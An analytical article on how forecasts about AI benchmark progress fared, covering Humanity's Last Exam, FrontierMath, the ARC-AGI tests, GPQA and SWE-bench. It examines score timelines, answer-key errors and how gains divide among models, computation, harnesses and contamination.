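Phan and colleagues designed "Humanity's Last Exam" to be "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind", but despite the name, they call it "far from the last benchmark for AI". According to *Don't Panic* (2026), a Texas A&M news article, the name doesn't predict the end of human relevance either.

The design goal has roughly held so far. HLE-Rolling, HLE-Diamond and FutureHouse's vetted set have replaced the original for some users, but all three are corrected, updated or selected versions of the same exam. The organisers also softened their description of the exam, from the final benchmark in an earlier abstract to an expert-level benchmark in the abstract of *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the version that *Nature* published in January 2026.

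Hendrycks and colleagues hoped in 2020 that MMLU would be an "enduring" goalpost, but that hope is also too vague to judge. Models took 39 months to pass 90%, which may or may not count as enduring, depending on what the designers meant.

The GPQA and SWE-bench papers contain even less that can be compared with later results. Rein and colleagues wanted questions whose answers a non-expert supervisor could not check, and researchers can still use GPQA to study such supervision with a weaker model, however well the best models score. Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench because older tests had saturated, which implies they hoped it would last longer, but they gave no date by which to judge that hope.

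### Humanity's Last Exam: 50% by the end of 2025

When the best multimodal model scored 8.0% on their benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), Phan and colleagues thought it "plausible that models could exceed 50% accuracy on HLE by the end of 2025". Their reason was that models had quickly gone from near zero to near perfect on earlier benchmarks.

Whether any system managed it depends on the questions and the tools. The table gives the scores from 2025 that matter.

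| Date in 2025 | System | Questions | Tools | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | Grok 4 Heavy | Text only | Yes | 50.7% |
| 9 July | Grok 4 Heavy | All | Yes | 44.4% |
| 6 November | Kimi K2 Thinking, heavy mode | Text only | Yes | 51.0% |
| November | Gemini 3 Deep Think | All | No | 41.0% |
| 11 December | GPT-5.2 Pro | All | No | 36.6% |
| 11 December | GPT-5.2 Pro | All | Yes | 50.0% |
| 29 December | Zoom Federated AI | All | Yes | 53.0% |

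xAI announced in *Grok 4* (2025) that Grok 4 Heavy was the first model to score 50% on the exam, but that score covers only the 2,158 questions without images. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* lists the system's score on all 2,500 questions as 44.4%. If both scores come from the same run, Grok 4 Heavy correctly answered about 1,094 of the text questions and only about 16 of the 342 with images.

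OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 50.0% with web search and Python. Because that figure is rounded, the model could have answered 1,249, 1,250 or 1,251 questions correctly, and only 1,251 would exceed 50%.

Eighteen days later, the video-conferencing company Zoom reported 53.0%. Its system combines models from several companies, and Zoom says that adding GPT-5.2 raised the score from 48.1%. It was the only system on Zoom's leaderboard to pass 50% on the full exam by the deadline, and it did so two days early. The leaderboard uses scores that developers, including Zoom, report themselves.

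Without tools, the best score fell well short of the forecast, at 41.0% for Deep Think in Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. The record had risen only to 48.4% by 12 February 2026, when Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) compared it with the forecast. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to pass 50% that April.

Phan and colleagues tested their models without tools, so the no-tools result is the natural one to compare with their forecast. Their own dashboard showed an even lower best score, 38.3% on 2 February 2026, according to Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026). On that reading the forecast was about three months too early. But "plausible" means only a fair chance, so a narrow miss is little evidence against the forecast.

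### FrontierMath: "safe for years"

AI models progressed much faster on FrontierMath than expected. When the benchmark came out in November 2024, Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, expected that AI would be unable to solve its problems for at least several years. Models solved half of the main set after 16 months and 87% of the corrected set after 19.

A mathematician who later wrote Tier 4 problems recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), the text of a lecture from that September, that people felt the test "would be safe for years" and that models would not exceed 5%. OpenAI's o3 passed 5% the month after the test's launch. The 5% figure is from memory and may be approximate, since the lecturer also dates the launch to December 2024, a month late. Nobody seems to have published it as a forecast.

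In 2024, Epoch AI also interviewed Tao, Timothy Gowers, Richard Borcherds and Evan Chen about the future of mathematics. The questions were about when AI would automate research, which is much harder than solving problems with known answers, so the interviews were not forecasts about FrontierMath, though they are sometimes read that way.

Borcherds guessed, with a great deal of uncertainty, that AI would overtake people at research in "about ten years or so." Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three or four years, because mathematicians would first need long experience of working alongside it. He thought full automation might be possible within a decade if someone paid for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Tao's forecast runs until 2027 or 2028 and Borcherds' until about 2034, so neither is due yet.

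Tao's prediction is already in doubt. *Calabi-Yau at 50* lists ten open problems that OpenAI's systems had solved by August 2026 and four solved by the start-up Axiom. But the lecturer also proposes a stricter measure, the Birch Test, named after the number theorist Bryan Birch. To pass, AI has to come up with a conjecture without human steering that is precise enough to state and hard enough that mathematicians want to work on it. As of the lecture, no major conjecture had passed. One near miss was a pattern in the statistics of elliptic curves, which the lecturer and three colleagues found with AI's help. Number theorists are still working on it, but people had guided the search. Tao's prediction may hold only if "research" includes deciding what to prove as well as proving it.

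In the same interviews, Tao also underestimated how soon AI would help with formal proofs. He thought that within about five years AI tools could help turn a mathematician's argument into a formal proof that a computer can check. Less than two years later, Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, in about fourteen million lines of code. A team led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London had planned to spend most of a decade on that project. Buzzard points out that Claude took a different route through the literature from his team's, which leaves his team with work to do. Borcherds was more accurate than Tao when he called AI "pretty close" to formalising much of human mathematics.

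### Epoch AI's estimate of what was within reach

In October 2025 Epoch AI made a more careful estimate by counting the private problems in Tiers 1–3 that at least one model had solved, then calculating how far that count could rise if the same models were run more times.

GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in a single run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, from 5.4 points for the first doubling to 1.5 for the last. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 would level off below 50%. ChatGPT agent, which could search the web, went from 27% in one run to 49% in 16, and by the same reasoning more runs would add about six points.

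All the models together had solved 57% of the problems. Epoch AI added seven percentage points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent and guessed another six for everything else, for a total of 70%. It then made the deliberately cautious assumption that 10% of the problems were faulty, which left 20% that were probably too hard for the models of the day.

The 2026 audit showed that this last step was wrong. Epoch AI had to correct or remove 43% of the problems, more than four times the share it had assumed.

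Of the 290 private problems, about 124 were faulty and 125 were unsolved. Even if models had matched the answer key on a third of the faulty problems, about 83 of the 125 unsolved ones would have been faulty. Epoch AI had also run GPT-5 100 more times on each of ten randomly chosen unsolved problems, without one success. On the same assumption, about seven of those ten were faulty, so further attempts at them were unlikely to help.

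The headline estimate, that under 70% was within reach, was probably right about the answer key but too pessimistic about the mathematics that the models of 2025 could do.

Epoch AI had also published a report on what AI would look like in 2030, which projected a score of 70% on FrontierMath in the first half of 2026. The best score on the original version was 52% that April, and its faulty answer key probably made 70% unattainable. Claude Fable 5 passed the projected score in June, the last month of the period, with 87% on the corrected version.

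Epoch AI had suggested that gains on problems some model had already solved would show that models had become more reliable, while gains on problems no model had solved would show new abilities. Up to April, greater reliability could explain all the gains, because the record score of 52% was below the 57% of problems that at least one model had already solved. After April, the switch to the corrected test makes it impossible to tell which explanation is right.

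### Chollet on the ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet's statements have held up better, mainly because he tied them to particular methods and models. In 2019 he wrote that no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, appeared able to tackle his puzzles. The record on the private set took five years to pass 50%, and passing it required language models retrained on each puzzle. His statement set no date and was right about the techniques of 2019.

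Chollet's most precise forecast came in December 2024, in ARC Prize's post on o3's results. He wrote that early data suggested ARC-AGI-2 might reduce o3's score to "under 30% even at high compute", while a smart person would still score over 95% without training. The released o3 scored 2.9% at its medium setting in April 2025, and ARC Prize estimated about 4% for the preview at its lower setting. Nobody ran the preview at the higher setting on the finished test, but it would almost certainly have scored under 30%, and probably well under. The forecast for people is more doubtful, because members of the public averaged 60%, though Chollet had specified smart people.

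A forecast about o3 is weak evidence about its successors. In December 2025, a year after Chollet's post, OpenAI reported 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro. Two months later, an updated version of Deep Think reached 84.6%, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*.

ARC Prize's announcement of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 did not predict when the test would be solved. It said the test pointed to "what's next", the gap between following instructions and exploring unaided. Five months later, GPT-6 Astra, run with the provider adapter, nearly closed that gap on ARC Prize's own measure. ARC Prize's one prediction, that harness ideas would move into the models, was correct but also had no date.

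In the announcement, ARC Prize also guaranteed that year's ARC-AGI-2 grand prize to the best open-source entry, which suggests that the organisers doubted anyone would reach the 85% mark. Nobody had reached it in earlier years, but four teams did in December.

### Outside forecasters

People with no stake in the tests did no better. They overestimated progress on Humanity's Last Exam and then badly underestimated it on FrontierMath. Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025) gives a median forecast of 64.6% from 14 forecasters for the best score on Humanity's Last Exam in 2025, and a snapshot with 24 forecasters put it at 55.4%. Traders in Manifold's *Humanity's Last Exam score in 2025* (2025), a market that uses play money, put the chance of a score above 50% at 55% that spring and 11% in December. In a spring 2026 snapshot of Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath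 Tier 4 score*, when the record was 42%, traders thought 60–70% was the most likely result for the year and gave a score of 90% or more a 4% chance. The average of their bets was about 67%. The record reached 100% that September, though on the corrected test, which the market's rules allow.

### Why forecasts missed

The table covers the forecasts specific enough to judge.

| Forecast | Made by | Outcome | Verdict |
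|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath resists AI for several years | Tao, November 2024 | 50% after 16 months | Too slow |
| Models stay below 5% on FrontierMath | Mood at launch, recalled in 2026 | Over 25% a month later | Too slow |
| o3 scores under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 | Chollet, December 2024 | 2.9% in April 2025 | Right |
| Over 50% on Humanity's Last Exam by end of 2025 | Phan and colleagues, January 2025 | 41.0% without tools, 53.0% with | Slightly too fast without tools |
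| 70% on FrontierMath by mid-2026 | Epoch AI, 2025 | 52% on the old version, 87% on the corrected one | Right on the corrected version |

Much of the error in the predictions came from judging by the models available at the time. When FrontierMath was released, the best models, including the first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved under 2% of it, so its designers had no warning of rapid progress from reasoning models. People expected a long wait when they based their forecasts on those scores and on the difficulty of the problems. The two forecasts that came closest on timing, from Phan and colleagues and from Epoch AI's report on 2030, were based on how fast earlier scores had risen.

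Forecasts based on trends can also be wrong. The traders on Tier 4 could see the scores climbing and still predicted about 30 points too low. An older forecast based on even less data did better. In 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy noted that computers had passed people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and extrapolated that they would do so at proving theorems by 2030. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, people took this for a joke because it rested on two data points, but it now looks conservative.

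Some forecasters also thought that AI would need new ideas. They were largely right, but the ideas arrived sooner than they expected. In Epoch AI's interviews, Tao said that some research areas have only about a dozen papers to learn from. Mathematicians also publish their best proofs and leave out the failed attempts that teach a student how to change course. To address these gaps, the interviewees suggested recording mathematicians as they correct AI and generating practice material with proof checkers. Epoch AI added a method that none of them had mentioned, reinforcement learning on a model's own chains of reasoning, as in o1. The models that later held the record on FrontierMath were all of that kind.

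The ARC-AGI puzzles followed a similar course. Larger models made little progress for years, then scores rose quickly once new methods arrived. *Calabi-Yau at 50* attributes the change in mathematics to several developments that matured together: agents that check one another's work, models that call outside programs, training on verifiable rewards, and more computation per question. Someone who expected these to arrive one after another, each taking several years, would have expected FrontierMath to last a long time.

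Uncounted errors in the answer keys can't explain the most mistaken forecast, the 5% limit on FrontierMath. Such errors lower scores, and o3 passed 5% anyway, so models would have beaten the forecast by more with a correct key. The errors did distort Epoch AI's estimate of the problems out of reach, because it treated broken questions as hard ones.

Errors in Humanity's Last Exam lowered models' scores and made Phan and colleagues' forecast less accurate. Zhai and colleagues' corrections raised the text-only scores of the models they tested by 7.8 to 11.5 points. A similar gain would have put Gemini 3 Deep Think between 49% and 52.5% without tools in November 2025, and the forecast would have been right or about one point too high.

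## The cases side by side

The times in the table run from a test's public release to the day someone published a score that passed the mark. An empty cell means no published score had reached the mark by early December 2026, and "none" means nobody has measured people under the test's conditions. The ARC-AGI rows use the average score of members of the public.

| Test | Released | Best score at release | Months to 50% | Months to human baseline | Months to about 90% | Conditions |
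|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9% | 18 or fewer | 39 (experts, 89.8%) | 39 | Public questions, no tools |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 20% (2020 contest) | 60 | 61 (64.2%) | 79 or fewer | Unpublished puzzles, two attempts |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 39% | 7 | 10 (PhDs, just under 70%) | 24 | Public questions, no tools |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33.2% | 4 | none | 20 | Public tasks, developer's own harness |
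| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | November 2024 | under 2% | 16 | 12 to 16 (teams, about 30% to 50%) | | Unpublished problems, Python |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 8.0% | under 15 | none | | Public questions, no tools |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 26.6% (February) | 11 | none | | Public questions, web search and code |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | about 3% | 8 | 11 (60%) | under 16 | Unpublished puzzles, two attempts |
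| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | July 2025 | 6.25% | 11 | none | 14 | Unpublished problems, Python |
| SWE-Bench Pro | September 2025 | 23.3% (about 42% with looser limits) | 2 | none | | Public tasks, developer's own harness |
| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 | 2.5% | | none | | Freelance projects, human reviewers |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | under 1% | 5 | 5 (about 48%) | 5 | Unpublished games, provider adapter |
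| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | under 1% | 5 | 5 (about 48%) | | Unpublished games, standard harness |
| FrontierMath Erdős | September 2026 | 3% | | none | | Open problems, $300 each |

This comparison excludes TASTE because random guessing scores 50% on it. It also excludes the full SWE-bench set because most developers moved to SWE-bench Verified within a year.

The Tier 4 starting score comes from Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a betting market that opened on the day Epoch AI announced the tier. OpenAI's o4-mini held the record at the time with 6.25%, or three of 48 problems.

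Some of the times depend on whether announced but unreleased models count. Scores on SWE-bench Verified passed 50% after four months because OpenAI reported 71.7% for its o3 preview in December 2024, but customers couldn't use that model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they could use, passed 50% two months later. On GPQA, OpenAI announced a score of 77.3% for o1 in September 2024 but released only o1-preview and o1-mini that day. Epoch AI lists them at 50% and 60%, both below the PhDs' score. If only released models counted, the time to beat the PhDs on GPQA would be about a year instead of ten months.

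Combining scores from two versions of a test distorts the times much more. The wiki page *AI Benchmarks* reports a gain of 67.3 points on SWE-bench in one year. That figure matches the difference between about 4% on the full set and o3's 71.7% on Verified, which is an easier set. On Verified alone, the gain was 38.5 points in four months.

### ARC-AGI-3, worked through

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026, when the best model scored 0.37%. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.95% with the provider adapter on 2 September, 5.3 months later.

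Scores rose little for most of that time. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% on day 106, and the other 92 points of the rise came in the last 55 days, with Claude Opus 5 reaching 30.16% on day 121.

With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the same day, so reaching 50% also took 161 days. The 90% cell is empty because, according to Faisal, the best standard-harness score in December was 81.2%, by Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on day 229.

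The date when models reached the human baseline depends on which baseline is used. OpenAI estimated that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, and GPT-6 Astra beat that with either harness. ARC Prize's own reference mark is 100%, and the first model it lists at that score is GPT-6.2, on 17 November (day 237). ARC Prize had already declared human parity in September, because GPT-6 Astra used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline.

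ARC Prize found that once frontier models understand how a game works, they generally play it about as efficiently as people, though it had expected AI to need many more actions even after it could finish the games. Models therefore tend to score either near zero or near full marks on a game, which helps explain why the average rose so steeply.

### What the cases have in common

Scores on most of the tests started below 10%, partly because some designers had removed tasks that earlier systems could solve. SWE-bench Verified started at 33.2% because OpenAI had instead removed tasks that were nearly impossible.

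After a slow start, scores usually rose quickly through the middle of the range. Epoch AI combines results from many tests by giving each model an ability C and each test a difficulty D, and modelling the score as

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is the steepness of the test. The score is 50% when ability equals difficulty. With a = 0.2, ten more points of ability raise a score from 0.2% to 1.8% when the model starts 30 points short, but from 27% to 73% when it starts five points short. Steady progress therefore looks like a long wait followed by a sudden rise.

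Software marked nearly all the tests on which scores reached 90%. The Remote Labor Index, the only test in the table that relies on human reviewers, has the lowest score among the tests more than six months old. But it is also one of the newest, and FrontierMath Erdős, which a proof checker marks, has an even lower official score.

Researchers usually found the errors late. FutureHouse published its audit of Humanity's Last Exam six months after the benchmark's release, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified after 18 months, and Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath after 19. When every model fails a question, it is difficult to tell whether the question is hard or its answer key is wrong. An error becomes easier to spot once a strong solver keeps disagreeing with the key. The audits of FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam also used models for some of the checking.

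### Where they differ

The length of the initial flat period varied most between benchmarks. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 took five years to reach 50%, while scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed below 8% for four months. GPQA had no flat period because GPT-4 already scored 14 points above chance when the test came out.

Models reached 90% within 16 months of release on three benchmarks with unpublished tasks (ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4). They took 20 months on SWE-bench Verified and 24 on GPQA, whose tasks anyone can download. The benchmarks with unpublished tasks are also newer, so this comparison can't show that keeping tasks unpublished has no effect. It does suggest that memorised answers were not the main reason models reached these scores.

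Tests with single short answers need little more than a prompt, and the harness hardly matters on GPQA. In software repair, the harness helps make a score possible. *State of Benchmarks*, a personal blog post, cites an Epoch AI finding that changing the harness moves SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% to 15%, more than the gap between leading models. The harness matters more on Humanity's Last Exam than on GPQA, but less than in software repair.

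### Where the gains came from

The table sorts the measured gains by cause. "Not measured" means the cause may have had an effect, but nobody has published an estimate.

| Test | Better models | More computation per task | Better harness or tools | Corrected answer key | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 45 points, GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under 1 point from 64 votes | Little or none | No correction | Not measured |
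| SWE-bench Verified | About half of the 44 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5 | Up to the other half, through thinking | 26 points for GPT-4 on the Lite subset | No correction since release | Could explain the last 6 points before February 2026 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 29 points, Opus 4.5 to Mythos 5 | 16 points for GPT-5 from looser limits | About 6 points for Opus 4.5 | No correction | None found for Opus 4.5, unclear for others |
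| ARC-AGI-1 | Not separated | 12 points for 172 times as much | Up to 44 points from test-time training | No correction | Not measured |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Most of the rise from 31% to 95.8% | Not separated | 23 points for Gemini 3 Pro | No correction | Not measured |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 55 points in eight weeks | 24 points, medium to maximum effort | 37 points for GPT-6 Astra | About half a point from a new scoring rule | Not measured |
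| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | Most of the rise to 50% | 4 points for ten times the tokens | Not separated | Up to all 35 points, April to June 2026 | A modest effect is possible |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | Part of the rise | Not separated | Not separated | Half to three-quarters of 48 points, April to June 2026 | No sign of an effect |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17 points in two months | Not separated | 8 to 13 points | 8 to 11.5 points, left out of official scores | Not measured |

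The evidence that models improved is strongest where one tester used the same method throughout, as Vals AI did on GPQA and ARC Prize did with its standard harness. Elsewhere, the column for better models shows the part of the gain that the other causes don't explain, so it includes any errors in estimating those causes.

A better model can score higher on FrontierMath Tier 4 without solving harder problems. The record doubled from nine problems in November 2025 to 18 in March 2026. Epoch AI reports that models had already solved 11 of the 15 problems GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January, and it credits GPT-5.4 with one new problem in March. The number of problems solved by at least one model therefore grew by about five, while the record grew by nine. Much of the gain came from one model solving, in a single run, problems that several models had previously solved between them.

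Testers can easily measure the effect of computation per task by changing one setting and rerunning the same model, but the results are noisy. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% on ARC-AGI-3 with reasoning effort set to "none", 17.5% at "low", and 62.7% at maximum. More computation also helps only if the model can use it. Someone with access to the transcripts of o3-mini's high-scoring FrontierMath run commented on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that the model reasoned at great length and caught its own mistakes fairly well.

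Testers can measure a harness's effect in the same way, by swapping the harness while keeping the model fixed. On the ARC-AGI-3 games that both harnesses solved, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, so the adapter's gain did not come from extra computation. But harness and model gains overlap, so the split depends on which one a tester changes first. The total gain from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.78% to GPT-6 Astra's 99.95% is 92 points. If the model is changed first, it accounts for 55 points and the adapter for 37. Nobody has published an adapter score for GPT-5.6 Sol on the semi-private games, but OpenAI's two memory settings nearly tripled its score on the public ones. If they did the same on the semi-private games, GPT-5.6 Sol would score about 22%, and the better model would account for the remaining 78 points. The model's share of the total gain is somewhere between 60% and 84%.

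The effect of correcting an answer key can be measured only when the same model has scores on both versions. On FrontierMath Tier 4, two models have both scores, but one of them probably ran with different settings on each version. On Humanity's Last Exam, Zhai and colleagues rescored seven models' answers, which is a cleaner test, although the size of the gain depends on their corrections being right.

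The measurements of contamination are the weakest. Epoch AI's paper on FrontierMath Erdős lists five weaknesses in the evidence that AI can do research mathematics, including undisclosed costs and unreported failures. A controlled benchmark fixes all of them except contamination. Some evidence points against a large effect on SWE-bench. *State of Benchmarks* describes a task from xarray, a Python library, whose public repair runs to more than 150 lines and fixes five separate problems, though the issue describes only one. None of more than 100 submissions solved it, so models were evidently not reciting every repair that was online.

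The table also leaves out how much effort went into solving each benchmark, which nobody has measured. ARC Prize's Kaggle contests drew 15,154 entries in 2025 and 98,208 in 2026, when there were two contests instead of one. Some of the jump in the winning ARC-AGI-2 score, from 24% to 91%, may come from more people trying.

### Why a shorter time is not faster progress

How long a test lasted depended heavily on how strong models already were when it came out. Models seem to have reached 50% sooner on the newer tests in the table, taking 60 months on ARC-AGI-1, eight on ARC-AGI-2 and five on ARC-AGI-3. But the dates when they passed 50% also cluster. In November and December 2025, models passed 50% on SWE-Bench Pro, ARC-AGI-2 and Humanity's Last Exam with tools, which were two, eight and 11 months old. IntuitionLabs dates ARC Prize's report of the first verified ARC-AGI-2 score above 50% to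 5 December. A year earlier, models had passed 50% on ARC-AGI-1 and SWE-bench Verified within weeks of each other, when the tests were five years and four months old, respectively.

Suppose that the best models gain ten points of ability a year and that a is 0.2 in Epoch AI's formula. A test 30 points above them at release takes three years to reach 50%, and a test 15 points above them takes 18 months. The models improve at the same rate in both cases, and their starting scores, 0.2% and 4.7%, are both very low. Difficulty also varies widely between tests of similar age and subject. In Epoch AI's published data on its index of model ability, GPT-5 mini scores 78% on a set of practice contest problems and 19% on FrontierMath at the same setting.

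The time scores took to rise from 50% to 90% is a better guide to the speed of progress, because it doesn't depend on how far behind models were at release. It was about 17 months on GPQA, 16 on SWE-bench Verified and at least 21 on MMLU, but seven on ARC-AGI-2 and about three on FrontierMath Tier 4. Scores have climbed faster on tests where models reached 50% more recently, as they would if progress had sped up.

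This is still weak evidence of a speed-up. There are only five tests, and they differ in steepness. On the corrected problems, models probably passed 50% on Tier 4 before June, in which case the climb took longer than three months. Faulty tasks may have slowed the last stretch on SWE-bench Verified. The measure doesn't work for ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter, because GPT-6 Astra passed both marks on the same day.
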